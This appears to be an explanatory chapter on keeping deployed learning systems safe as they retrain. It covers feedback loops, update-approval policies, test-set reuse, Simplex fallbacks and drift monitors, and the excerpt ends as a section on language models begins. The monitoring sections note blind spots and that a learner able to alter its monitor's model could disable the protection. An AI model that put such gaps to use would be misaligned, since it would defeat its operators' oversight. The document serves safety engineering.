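Vaid, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, calls the result a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals track the patients whom predictions have affected. That is the right first step, but hospitals must still decide what to do with those patients' records. Leaving the records out of training removes many of the sickest patients. Adding treatment as an input to the model works only if some similar patients went untreated. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the data has the same gap as the log in which u was always −0.8x.

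Excitation would fill the gap, but here it would mean withholding treatment at random from people who probably need it. Doctors could ethically vary treatment only where they are unsure whether it helps. Otherwise the hospital has to rely on records from before the model was introduced or from wards that don't use it, and the patients in those records may differ in other ways from the patients the model is used for now.

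### When repeated retraining settles down

Retraining a model on data it has influenced doesn't always end badly, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it converges. A prediction is performative, in the paper's terms, if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval is in a similar loop.

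Suppose the cooling controller predicts the afternoon load each morning and cools the building early if the prediction is high, which reduces the afternoon load:

afternoon load = 150 − 0.5 × predicted load

If the first model predicts 110 kW, the measured load is 95 kW. The retrained model predicts 95 kW, and the load is then 102.5 kW. Further retraining gives predictions of 102.5, 98.75 and 100.6 kW, which approach 100 kW, where prediction and measurement agree. A model that predicts 100 kW is "performatively stable", because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model.

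Now suppose the building responds more strongly, so that the load is 220 − 1.2 × predicted load. A prediction of 100 kW would still match the measured load, but successive models predict 110, 88, 114.4, 82.7 and 120.7 kW, and the swings keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, which limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A high γ means that the loss curves steeply around its minimum, so a modest change in the data can't shift the best parameters far. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the cooling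 example with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The first building, with an ε of 0.5, meets this condition, but the second, with an ε of 1.2, does not.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. The hospital example violates the limit on sensitivity, because a tiny change in estimated risk can move a whole group of similar patients across the treatment threshold. Their paper includes a similar threshold case in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

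Two further assumptions are hard to satisfy in a plant. The first is that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, which fails if the plant adds a server room. The second, made in the basic result, is that data is unlimited. With a finite number of records, the condition becomes twice as strict, and the model is guaranteed only to get close to the stable point. The number of records it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each record.

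The loss of a large neural network generally isn't strongly convex in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines the problem in terms of the network's predictions. This makes sense because the people or equipment that receive the predictions respond to them and never see the parameters. A provider seldom knows ε in advance, but a practical check is to compare successive versions. If each retraining changes the predictions more than the last one did, the provider should stop and look for a feedback loop.

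*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier versions of the model. In the second building, a model trained equally on the last two rounds of data would predict 110, 88, 101.2, 106.5, 95.4 and 98.9 kW, and eventually settle at 100 kW. As with replay, some of the old data may be out of date.

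A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the model's own prediction. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles at a parameter of 0.22, although 0.25 would give a smaller error. They prove that the stable and best models are close when the data isn't very sensitive to the model. But error measures only how well the predictions match the outcomes. A bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts can have a stable, accurate model that leaves its customers worse off.

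## Testing each update before it replaces the approved version

Retraining can settle on a stable model that is worse than the one it replaces, so every new version needs a test before it takes control. Designing one careful test is fairly easy, but designing a long series of them is harder because small mistakes in the approvals add up and developers gradually learn what scores well on the test set.

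### From training to full release

For example, one update corrects the cooling model for the new server room. The provider trained this update on readings from 1 to 14 June and begins testing it on 29 June, after the two-week quarantine.

The provider first tests each update on the original held-out year, divided into bands by outdoor temperature. That year predates the server room, so a correct new version would appear to be off by 20 kW, and the provider has to add 20 kW to every recorded load. Suppose the limit is an average error of 8 kW in each band. A candidate with all its parameters retrained passes below 32 °C but is off by 15 kW above it, because June had no weather that hot. The provider then returns to the validated version and retrains only its offset, and this candidate passes in every band.

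The next step is to compare the candidate with the validated version on the readings from 15 to 28 June, which neither version learned from. Both predict the same records, so an easy fortnight can't favour one of them. The validated version is off by about 20 kW and the candidate by 6 kW, which makes the choice simple. Most updates bring much smaller changes, so the provider should decide beforehand how much worse a new version may be and how strong the evidence must be.

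The candidate then runs alongside the old version for a week, in what engineers often call shadow mode. It reads the live sensors and calculates valve settings, but only the old version's settings reach the valves. This can reveal faults that don't show up in stored records, such as a sensor that now reports in Fahrenheit or a calculation that takes longer than the five minutes available.

Parallel running can't show how the building would respond to the candidate's own actions. The false model from the closed-loop example would predict every reading correctly during a week of parallel running. But a controller designed from that model to close the whole temperature gap in one step would have a gain of 5.6, compared with 0.8 for the old controller. Engineers should therefore compare the proposed settings as well as the predictions.

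A limited release gives the candidate real control over a small part of the plant, here one of ten floors from 6 July. If a fault appears on one day in twenty, the chance of seeing it within two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Testing in ten buildings over the same two weeks would raise the chance above 99%, but only if the fault occurs independently in each building. A fault that occurs only in hot weather could be missed in all ten if those two weeks are cool.

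On 20 July the candidate takes over the other nine floors. The release record should still list the conditions it has encountered in real use, so far only those of two weeks in July.

### Rollback

The old version stays installed after the full release so that the operator can return to it within minutes. The provider and operator should agree beforehand when to switch back, for example when rooms have been more than 2 °C from their target for an hour, so that people dealing with a failing plant don't also have to debate the rule.

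Restoring the parameters may not be enough, because the old version might also need its own input scaling and safety limits. If it starts from the valve positions it last used in July, the valves may jump, so the operator should load the current positions first. The operator should also practise the switch on one floor before an emergency.

The old version can also go out of date. Running it in the background after the release shows whether it would still do better than its replacement. At the plant, restoring the old version would bring back the 20 kW error, so the plant also needs a simple fallback that depends on neither version, such as a fixed thermostat rule. Some damage can't be undone by a rollback. For example, a hospital can restore an old model in minutes, but the decisions doctors made with the new one will still stand.

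### How acceptable updates add up

Engineers often let a new version be slightly worse than the current one, perhaps because it is cheaper to run or because the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. If the rule allows each update to lose one percentage point of accuracy, ten updates can take a model from 90% to 80% even though each one followed the rule. The remedy, as with the level 3 limit on changed predictions, is to compare each candidate with a fixed version.

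A useless update can also pass by chance. In a statistical test at the 5% level, this happens one time in twenty. If the provider submits twenty useless updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using a fixed reference doesn't reduce this risk. Testing each update at the 0.25% level would bring the total risk back to about 5%, but it would also reject more real improvements.

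### Approval as a series of hypothesis tests

Drug regulators were already familiar with "bio-creep", a gradual decline in quality across successive approvals. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, then serve as the comparison for the next drug, which may be slightly worse again. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether automatic approval of software updates would cause the same decline, and designed policies to prevent it.

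In this framework, a developer proposes a new version in every round. The policy presumes each update is unacceptable and approves it only if data collected after the proposal gives enough evidence otherwise. An acceptable update is better than its reference on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. The simulations used sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five percentage points. This definition still allows creep, because a developer can give up a little sensitivity for a slightly smaller gain in specificity in one update, then do the reverse in the next.

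Feng and colleagues define two ways to count errors over a window of recent rounds:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of approvals that were unacceptable compared with *any* previously approved version. Comparing only with the latest version would miss gradual decline.
- The bad approval and benchmark ratios divide mistakes by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions that have tested as superior to the previous benchmark. One ratio covers bad approvals, and the other covers versions wrongly named as benchmarks. A developer can't improve the ratios by switching back and forth between two equally good versions, because neither would become a new benchmark.

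The researchers built one policy for each measure, BAC for the count and BABR for the ratios. Both compare a candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stop at the first failure. Each policy has a limited error budget, and every series of tests uses some of it. A strict budget lowers the chance of approving small improvements. BAC recovers budget as old tests leave the window, while BABR also gains some for each new benchmark.

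The researchers compared BAC and BABR with four simpler policies and ran each simulation 50 times. BAC and BABR had a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds, while Reset and Baseline tested every update at the 5% level. The first scenario lasted 200 rounds, and each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The second lasted 100 rounds, and proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. In the third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset for 40 rounds.

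| Policy | Compares a candidate with | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals | Average sensitivity, growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | Nothing, approves everything | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
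| BAC | Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | Every approved version | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Reset allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity and specificity both fell by about seven points. Baseline avoided bio-creep, but in the second scenario, after the model had improved, it still accepted much worse versions as long as they beat the original. A fixed reference is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and each candidate should also be compared with the best version approved so far.

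Caution slowed improvement in the third scenario, where almost every update helped. All the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but BAC and BABR reached it later, so their average sensitivity over the 40 rounds was about ten points below Blind's.

An error budget of 0.2 per window still allows two or three bad approvals over 200 rounds. A window covering the system's whole life would be stricter, but the budget would eventually run out and approvals would almost stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. On the permission scale, that would be level 3 with regular returns to level 2.

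### When conditions change

All of this assumes a constant population and data source. In another simulation, candidates were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them and finished with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the first version left unchanged. Averaged over the whole run, specificity was 0.687 with BAC and 0.711 with the first version.

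*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) assumes that conditions can change, but only slowly enough that no candidate's expected loss, or error score, rises by more than a known amount above its average over recent rounds. Changes within that limit can be caused by the model itself, for example when doctors start to trust it. Every round must also supply new, correctly labeled cases that represent current patients.

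The method, called learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies at once. They range from approving everything to never making a prediction, and each has a weight that changes after every round:

new weight = old weight × exp(−λ × loss), then rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

With λ = 1.6, two strategies that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 end the round with weights of 58% and 42%. The system in use is a weighted mixture of what the strategies recommend. It can also abstain for a fixed penalty, for example by referring a patient to a doctor.

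Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below the loss from always abstaining, meaning never making a prediction, plus a chosen margin. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the guaranteed ceiling was 1.6 times that loss. This limits the harm but doesn't guarantee that updates improve anything. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole period, so a long good stretch could offset a bad month.

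In practice the method did better than its guarantee. The version that could choose among 12 settings matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations. Feng also replayed ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with a new model every quarter. The unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while learning-to-approve kept the average at about 0.08. Approving every update blindly did slightly better, at 0.075, because the data changed slowly and most updates helped, which an operator couldn't have known in advance.

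For the cooling plant, abstaining could mean handing control to the fixed thermostat rule. The operator would need to know how much this would reduce comfort and increase electricity use, and to estimate the fastest that conditions could change. The server room alone would exceed any limit based on ordinary seasonal drift.

### Using the same test set again

The policies above test each version on new data, which takes time to collect. The cooling plant has only about 60 hours above 32 °C a year, so the provider will be tempted to test on the same hours again.

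Suppose a test set contains 400 cases and 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves each score up or down by about two points, and if those movements are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 85%. A provider that releases that candidate will report a five-point gain that doesn't exist. The effect is smaller if the candidates are similar, because their scores will be similar too. It grows if developers use each result to design the next candidate, because they start to fit the model to chance features of the test set, even without seeing its records.

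Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately tried to overfit to reused test data. The original model was already ideal, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. Testing each change at the 10% significance level on the same 100 cases led to at least one bad approval in 75% of runs. By the end, AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

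One defence is to limit what developers learn from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a program called Thresholdout that controls the developer's access to the held-out data. If a model's scores on the training and held-out data are close, the program only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the developer doesn't overfit too often.

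Their other method gives only a yes or no result. Twenty such results can form about a million sequences, and the developer's next candidate may depend on the sequence so far. A simple correction has to cover every possible sequence, so keeping the total risk at 5% would require a significance level of about one in 20 million for each test. Few updates would pass at that level with a test set of ordinary size.

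Feng and colleagues make this less severe. Their procedures also give only yes-or-no answers, but they reuse the error budget from successful tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. In the most effective one, the developer writes down an updating plan in advance, and the correction is small if the developer mostly follows it. With 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, this procedure approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under the simple correction, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, though the differences were smaller.

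Overfitting seems less of a danger in ordinary practice than in these simulations. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for the heavily used ImageNet benchmark and found that the models' ranking hardly changed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that a review of more than a hundred data-science competitions also found little substantial overfitting.

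This is reassuring for choosing the better of two models, but less so for meeting a fixed error limit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* adds that accuracy dropped noticeably on new test sets, even though improvements mostly carried over. Medical and industrial test sets also tend to be much smaller than ImageNet.

Testing by condition creates another difficulty because it gives developers several scores instead of one. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require ten times as many records instead of twice as many. In the paper's experiments, restricted feedback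 alone was enough to overfit four language-model benchmarks, although this took thousands of submissions.

A practical compromise is to keep two test sets. Developers use one freely and see its scores for each condition. The other stays sealed until a version is ready for release, and developers then learn only whether that version passed or failed the whole set of limits. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that Kaggle, a competition platform, divides its test data in a similar way. But a sealed set can still be overused. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores from one private set of 100 tasks. The provider should therefore add new records to the sealed set every year and move some of the old ones into training.

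### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Testing an update also requires knowing the right answer. The cooling plant's meters provide it within minutes, but Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose results are checked against whether the patient is diagnosed within 30 months. With monthly updates, the developer would release 30 versions before the outcomes for the first were complete. The developer can either release updates less often or use an earlier sign, such as a scan result, after checking on old records that it predicts the final outcome.

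Missing outcomes can also bias the comparison in favour of the current version. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the current model flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. If the hospital gives a confirmatory test only to flagged patients, its records contain only the 80 cases the model found. The model's sensitivity looks like 100% when it is 80%. A better candidate might find ten of the 20 missed cases, but the records list those patients as healthy, so the comparison would count ten correct warnings as false alarms.

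The hospital can correct this by testing a random sample of the patients the model didn't flag. A 10% sample would be 83 people and would include about two missed cases, which suggests about 20 in total. An estimate based on so few cases is rough, so the hospital would need to combine samples over many months. Sampling doesn't help when a warning succeeds, because treatment then prevents the outcome that would have confirmed the prediction.

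### Evidence from working systems

Published tests of these approval policies still rely on simulations and stored records. The FDA and the University of California, San Francisco began a joint project on the subject in December 2020 to inform predetermined change control plans, in which a regulator approves future changes in advance. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* lists three papers from the project, including the one on reusing test data.

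*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that compares each candidate with a fixed reference and fixed minimum scores. It can approve a candidate, approve it conditionally, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a test with hospital records, one update to a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.702, above the minimum of 0.66. The system still sent it for review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the original version's, more than the permitted drop of 0.015. With only a minimum safety score, the system would have rejected just one of the 11 versions, one that the researchers had trained on deliberately corrupted data.

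They also designed most of the other problem cases to trigger particular decisions, so the sepsis test mainly shows that the rules work as written. A second test used brain scans from different groups of patients and required each candidate to score at least as well as the last fully approved version on the same fixed test set. After one version scored 0.742, AEGIS rejected all five later candidates, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

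That rule doesn't account for chance, so it would reject about half of all candidates that are exactly as good as the current version. The score of 0.742 was also the highest of the series on a test set used for every version, so luck may have contributed to it. AEGIS can use confidence intervals instead, which would account for chance variation but not for the repeated use of one test set. Afdideh and colleagues didn't test the system in a live hospital or measure the staff time the reviews would take, which could determine whether a hospital keeps doing them.

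## Limits that hold while the system is learning

At levels 3 to 5, a model can change without a person reviewing the result, sometimes before a test could finish. These systems therefore also need limits that apply during operation.

### Limits on the parameters

In the earlier room example, noise alone drove the controller's gain from 0.8 to 4, where control fails. Control engineers counter this kind of drift with several standard changes to the learning rule. The review *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes three of them: projection, dead zones and leakage. The table applies each to the room, where x is the gap in °C.

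| Limit | Update rule | What happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | new gain = old gain + 0.01x² | Reaches 4 in three weeks |
| Projection | The same, then move the result to the nearest value between 0.5 and 1.5 | Reaches 1.5 in five days and stays there |
| Dead zone | The same if the gap is more than 0.5 °C, otherwise no change | Reaches 4 in about five months |
| Leakage | new gain = old gain + 0.01x² − 0.001 × (old gain − 0.8) | Settles near 1.26 |

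Projection keeps a parameter inside an allowed set. With several parameters, the set may be a region instead of a range. At the edge of the region, the controller in *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017) removes the part of the update that points outwards and keeps the part that runs along the edge.

The set is hard to choose. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that the researchers knew of no well-defined procedure for setting the upper bound. It suggests running the controller without projection to see how far the parameters move, which is reasonable on a test stand but less so in an occupied building. An engineer who trusts the simple room model might allow gains up to 3, safely below 4, but control already fails at 2 if the chilled water arrives one step late.

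Ranges that look cautious separately can also combine badly. Suppose the controller estimates a and b, the two numbers in the room model, and sets its gain to a/b. If a may vary from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from 0.3 to 0.7, the gain can reach 4, when a = 1.2 and b = 0.3.

A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise. In the table, it only slows the drift. The threshold of 0.5 °C is twice the typical gap at the start, so the controller skips about 95% of its updates. The remaining 5% are the largest, and at first they make up a quarter of the total adjustment. A dead zone works properly when the noise has a known maximum and the threshold is above it. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* notes that the bounds needed to set the threshold may be unknown. A very wide dead zone avoids the drift but also prevents the controller from learning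 about small, real changes. Designers can put a dead zone inside a projection limit, as in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026), so that the outer limit still holds if the threshold is wrong.

Leakage, which engineers call σ-modification, moves a parameter slightly back towards a fixed value at every step. That value is usually zero, but for a system that has passed its tests, the validated value is a better target. The drawback is that the controller never fully learns a real change. Suppose the building's load rises by 11 kW. At each reading, the level 4 controller moves its offset by 1% of the error, but leakage also moves the offset 0.1% of the way back to the validated value. The two movements cancel once the offset has risen by 10 kW, leaving a permanent error of 1 kW.

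A larger change leaves a larger error. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) makes the same criticism of the usual version, adding that nobody can calculate the remaining error in advance because it depends on the unknown parameter. *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) explains that one variant, e-modification, makes the pull proportional to the error. Because the pull then fades as the error does, the offset can rise by the full 11 kW if the pull is weak enough.

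### Stopping once the controller works

Another option is to keep the learning rule unchanged but switch it off when control is good. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam. One shaker vibrated the beam 20 times a second, while an adaptive controller used a second shaker to cancel the motion. When the controller kept learning after it had suppressed the vibration, its parameters drifted and the vibration returned. The suppression lasted if the controller froze its parameters once the recent average vibration fell below a threshold.

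An ordinary dead zone works poorly here because it reacts to each reading separately, and a vibrating beam passes through zero many times a second. Paredes Salazar and Goel averaged over roughly ten readings, enough to smooth the signal without much delay. They tested one beam at one vibration frequency. They did not prove that the parameters stay bounded, and left that to future work.

The threshold also works only if the noise stays the same. In the room example, the typical gap falls from 0.25 to 0.20 °C as the gain improves, so a threshold of 0.22 °C would stop the learning in time. If windier weather raised the noise from 0.20 to 0.25 °C, the typical gap could never fall below 0.25 °C, so learning would start again and this threshold would not stop it.

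### Limits on the commands

Parameter limits help only if engineers know which parameter values are safe, and for a large neural network they usually don't. They can often identify safe commands more easily. In a 2024 paper that sets no requirements, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that trust can depend on the wider design rather than on the component itself. They suggest this because no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

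The basic output limit is a clip:

command sent = the allowed value nearest to the command proposed

Suppose a separate conventional program keeps the room controller's adjustment, u, between −1 and 1, so that no step can change the temperature by more than 0.5 °C. The badly designed controller with a gain of 5.6, which produced swings of more than 10 °C without this limit, now produces swings of about half a degree. The occupants might not notice, but the valves still move back and forth every five minutes, which wears them out.

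The same clip can also block a correct response. If strong sunshine warms the room by 0.6 °C every five minutes and the clip limits cooling to 0.5 °C in that time, the room warms by 1.2 °C an hour whatever command the controller sends. The operator therefore has to set the limits for the worst conditions the plant must handle, which allows more harmful commands on ordinary days.

A clip can also corrupt the learning. Suppose the controller proposes −5.6, the clip limits the command to −1, and the room cools by 0.5 °C. If the log records the proposed command, each unit of cooling appears to lower the temperature by 0.09 °C (0.5/5.6) instead of the true 0.5 °C. A controller that learns from this record will underestimate the cooling effect and raise its gain further. To prevent this, the log must record the command that reached the valve.

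Commands that are each acceptable on their own can cause harm when they add up. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance for a reactor's turbine plant. Its advice might lead to more turbine shutdowns and then more reactor shutdowns, which would put unnecessary demands on the safety systems. A limit on each recommendation might not prevent this, so the operator would also need to limit the total reduction in maintenance.

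### A fallback that takes over in time

Whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes mechanisms that let a controller's commands through unless they would lead to danger. In one common form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor then hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers needn't repeat the verification each time that controller changes, which makes the method especially useful for a controller that learns.

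The monitor has to act before the controlled system reaches a forbidden state. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set (the states that break no rule now) from the safe set (the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules).

The cooling plant has a similar problem if its water must stay above 2 °C to avoid freezing. The fallback is to switch off the chiller, but cold refrigerant continues to cool the water for a while. Suppose the rate of cooling then falls by 0.1 °C per minute every minute. If T is the water temperature and r the current rate of cooling, the water will reach:

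lowest temperature = T − r²/(2 × 0.1)

Suppose also that the learned controller can increase the rate of cooling by at most 0.1 °C per minute every minute, and does so:

| Time | Water temperature | Rate of cooling | Lowest temperature if the fallback takes over now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 5.55 °C | 0.5 °C per minute | 4.30 °C |
| 1 min | 5.00 °C | 0.6 °C per minute | 3.20 °C |
| 2 min | 4.35 °C | 0.7 °C per minute | 1.90 °C |

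After two minutes the water is still more than 2 °C above the limit, but the fallback can no longer stop it from falling below. If the monitor runs once a minute and checks only whether the fallback could recover now, it will let the learned controller continue at 5.00 °C and detect the problem a minute too late.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a better test, which calculates what would happen if the main controller ran for one more interval before the fallback took over. At 5.00 °C, the worst case is the 1.90 °C in the last row, so the monitor switches immediately and the water gets no colder than 3.20 °C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes another approach, which shrinks the safe set by a margin based on the length of the interval and the state's maximum rate of change.

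Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback from the current state each time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, advance calculation saves computing time during operation but becomes impractical for complex systems and often produces a smaller set than necessary. A smaller set is still safe, but the monitor takes control from the learned controller more often. Simulation is easier to update when the plant changes, but a longer forecast is more vulnerable to noise and model errors.

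Both depend on an accurate model of the fallback. If a worn valve makes the cooling rate fall by only 0.05 °C per minute every minute, switching to the fallback at 5.00 °C lets the water reach 1.4 °C. The operator should therefore test the real fallback regularly. The learning program also mustn't be able to change the monitor's model, because a bad update could then disable the protection meant to catch it.

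The fallback can fail at the same time as the controller it protects against. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback, which is a reason to run them on separate hardware. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate learned components can share the same faults. An earlier version of the cooling model is useful for rollback, but it may have the same weakness in hot weather as the version that replaced it, so it is a poor choice for this fallback.

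Verifying the fallback in advance isn't always possible. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that step. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

There should also be a rule for when the learned controller regains control. If it takes over as soon as the water is safe, it may cause the same problem a few minutes later. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable alone, and recommends keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time. The log should also show which controller was in control; otherwise, the learned controller may learn from the fallback's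 recoveries as if they were its own.

Run-time assurance has saved lives in service, though in the best-known case it supervised a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system took control and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The designers had ranked preventing collisions below making sure the system did no harm and didn't interfere with the pilot, because pilots could turn it off. One pilot thought a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably make pilots turn it off.

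### Keeping the learning separate

A provider can also limit damage by freezing the validated model and storing everything the system learns in a separate part. Removing that part restores the validated version immediately. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots. The networks for perception, planning and action stay frozen after training, and the robot stores what it learns in a memory of "capsules". Each capsule records a movement, corrections to it and the situation in which to use them.

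The robot adds a capsule when the frozen model is unsure, the situation is near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and sensors confirm that the action succeeded. When it meets a similar situation later, it adjusts the stored movement to fit the new positions of the objects. If several capsules apply, their combined correction can't exceed the largest stored correction. This is closest to level 4, but the limit is weaker than a fixed range because one large, wrong correction raises it.

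The best evidence is about how much a system forgets as it learns. Singh and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments, learned one after another. Learning the later environments reduced success in the earlier ones by an average of 0.5 percentage points. With low-rank adaptation, the loss was 11.4 points. They didn't repeat the test on physical robots.

The evidence for improvement in use is weaker. The paper's main figure is an average gain of 13.9 points across types of skill. When each robot was tested on the same tasks before and after learning, the gains were only 1.8 to 2.4 points. The drone's test had 30 trials, repeated with three random seeds, so its gain of 2.4 points is about two extra successes in 90. Singh and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the robot stores a wrong capsule, which it could then reuse. Six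 of the ten authors work for Skylark Labs, the company that built the training dataset.

Separation also prevents the system from applying what it learns in one condition to others. Suppose the cooling model stays frozen and the controller learns one correction for each band of outdoor temperature. Readings from mild days can no longer spoil the predictions for hot ones. But when the server room opens, the controller has to learn the same 20 kW separately in every band, and the band above 32 °C stays wrong until the weather is hot enough to provide readings. A single correction for all temperatures would fix the hot band too, but would also spread any mistake to it.

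### Monitors and their blind spots

Monitors look for changes that the other limits don't prevent. Three common kinds would work as follows at the cooling plant:

| Monitor | What it compares | Likely false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Recent inputs with those in the tests | A hot week that the model handles well | The server room, which leaves the outdoor temperature unchanged |
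| Prediction error | Predictions with measurements | A faulty heat meter | A wrong model that fits the current controller's data |
| Distance from the validated version | The current model with the validated one | A correct adjustment for the server room | A change in the plant that the model hasn't learned |

A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but detects real problems later. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 kW, and the alarm goes off at 18 kW. About 0.27% of readings will then exceed the threshold by chance, which is five or six a week in one building, or about 40 a day for a provider with fifty buildings.

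Averaging the errors allows a lower threshold but takes time. With the correlation used earlier, the plant's readings provide as much information as one independent reading every 3.3 hours. An alarm set at three standard errors needs almost two days to have an even chance of detecting a 5 kW change, and 11 days for a 2 kW change. By then, a controller that learns every five minutes may have adapted to the change and removed the error. The monitor should therefore also track the errors of the validated version, which doesn't adapt.

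The simplest way to measure a system's distance from the validated version is to add up the changes in its parameters, but this can mislead because a small change can have a large effect. In the room example, a gain of 3.9 halves a temperature gap in a little over an hour, while a gain of 4.1 doubles it in about the same time. Small changes can also multiply in a neural network. If each of 20 layers amplifies its input by 5% more than before and nothing rescales the signal between them, the output is 2.65 times as large as before. Conversely, doubling the output of one linear layer and halving the weights of the next changes many parameters but not the result.

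Like parallel running, a better monitor compares the two versions' commands, but it uses the same stored situations each time. It would detect the gain of 5.6 but not the difference between 3.9 and 4.1, because for a gap of 1 °C those two gains produce nearly identical adjustments of −3.9 and −4.1. To detect that only one of these controllers is stable, the monitor has to simulate what each would do over several hours.

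## Language models and agents that learn from their users

A chatbot's operational data consists mostly of conversations, in which people accept an answer, rate it, complain or leave. These reactions are plentiful, but they show only whether the user was satisfied, whereas a cooling plant's meters show whether a prediction was right. A satisfied user may still have received a wrong or harmful answer.

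### What learns from use in late 2026

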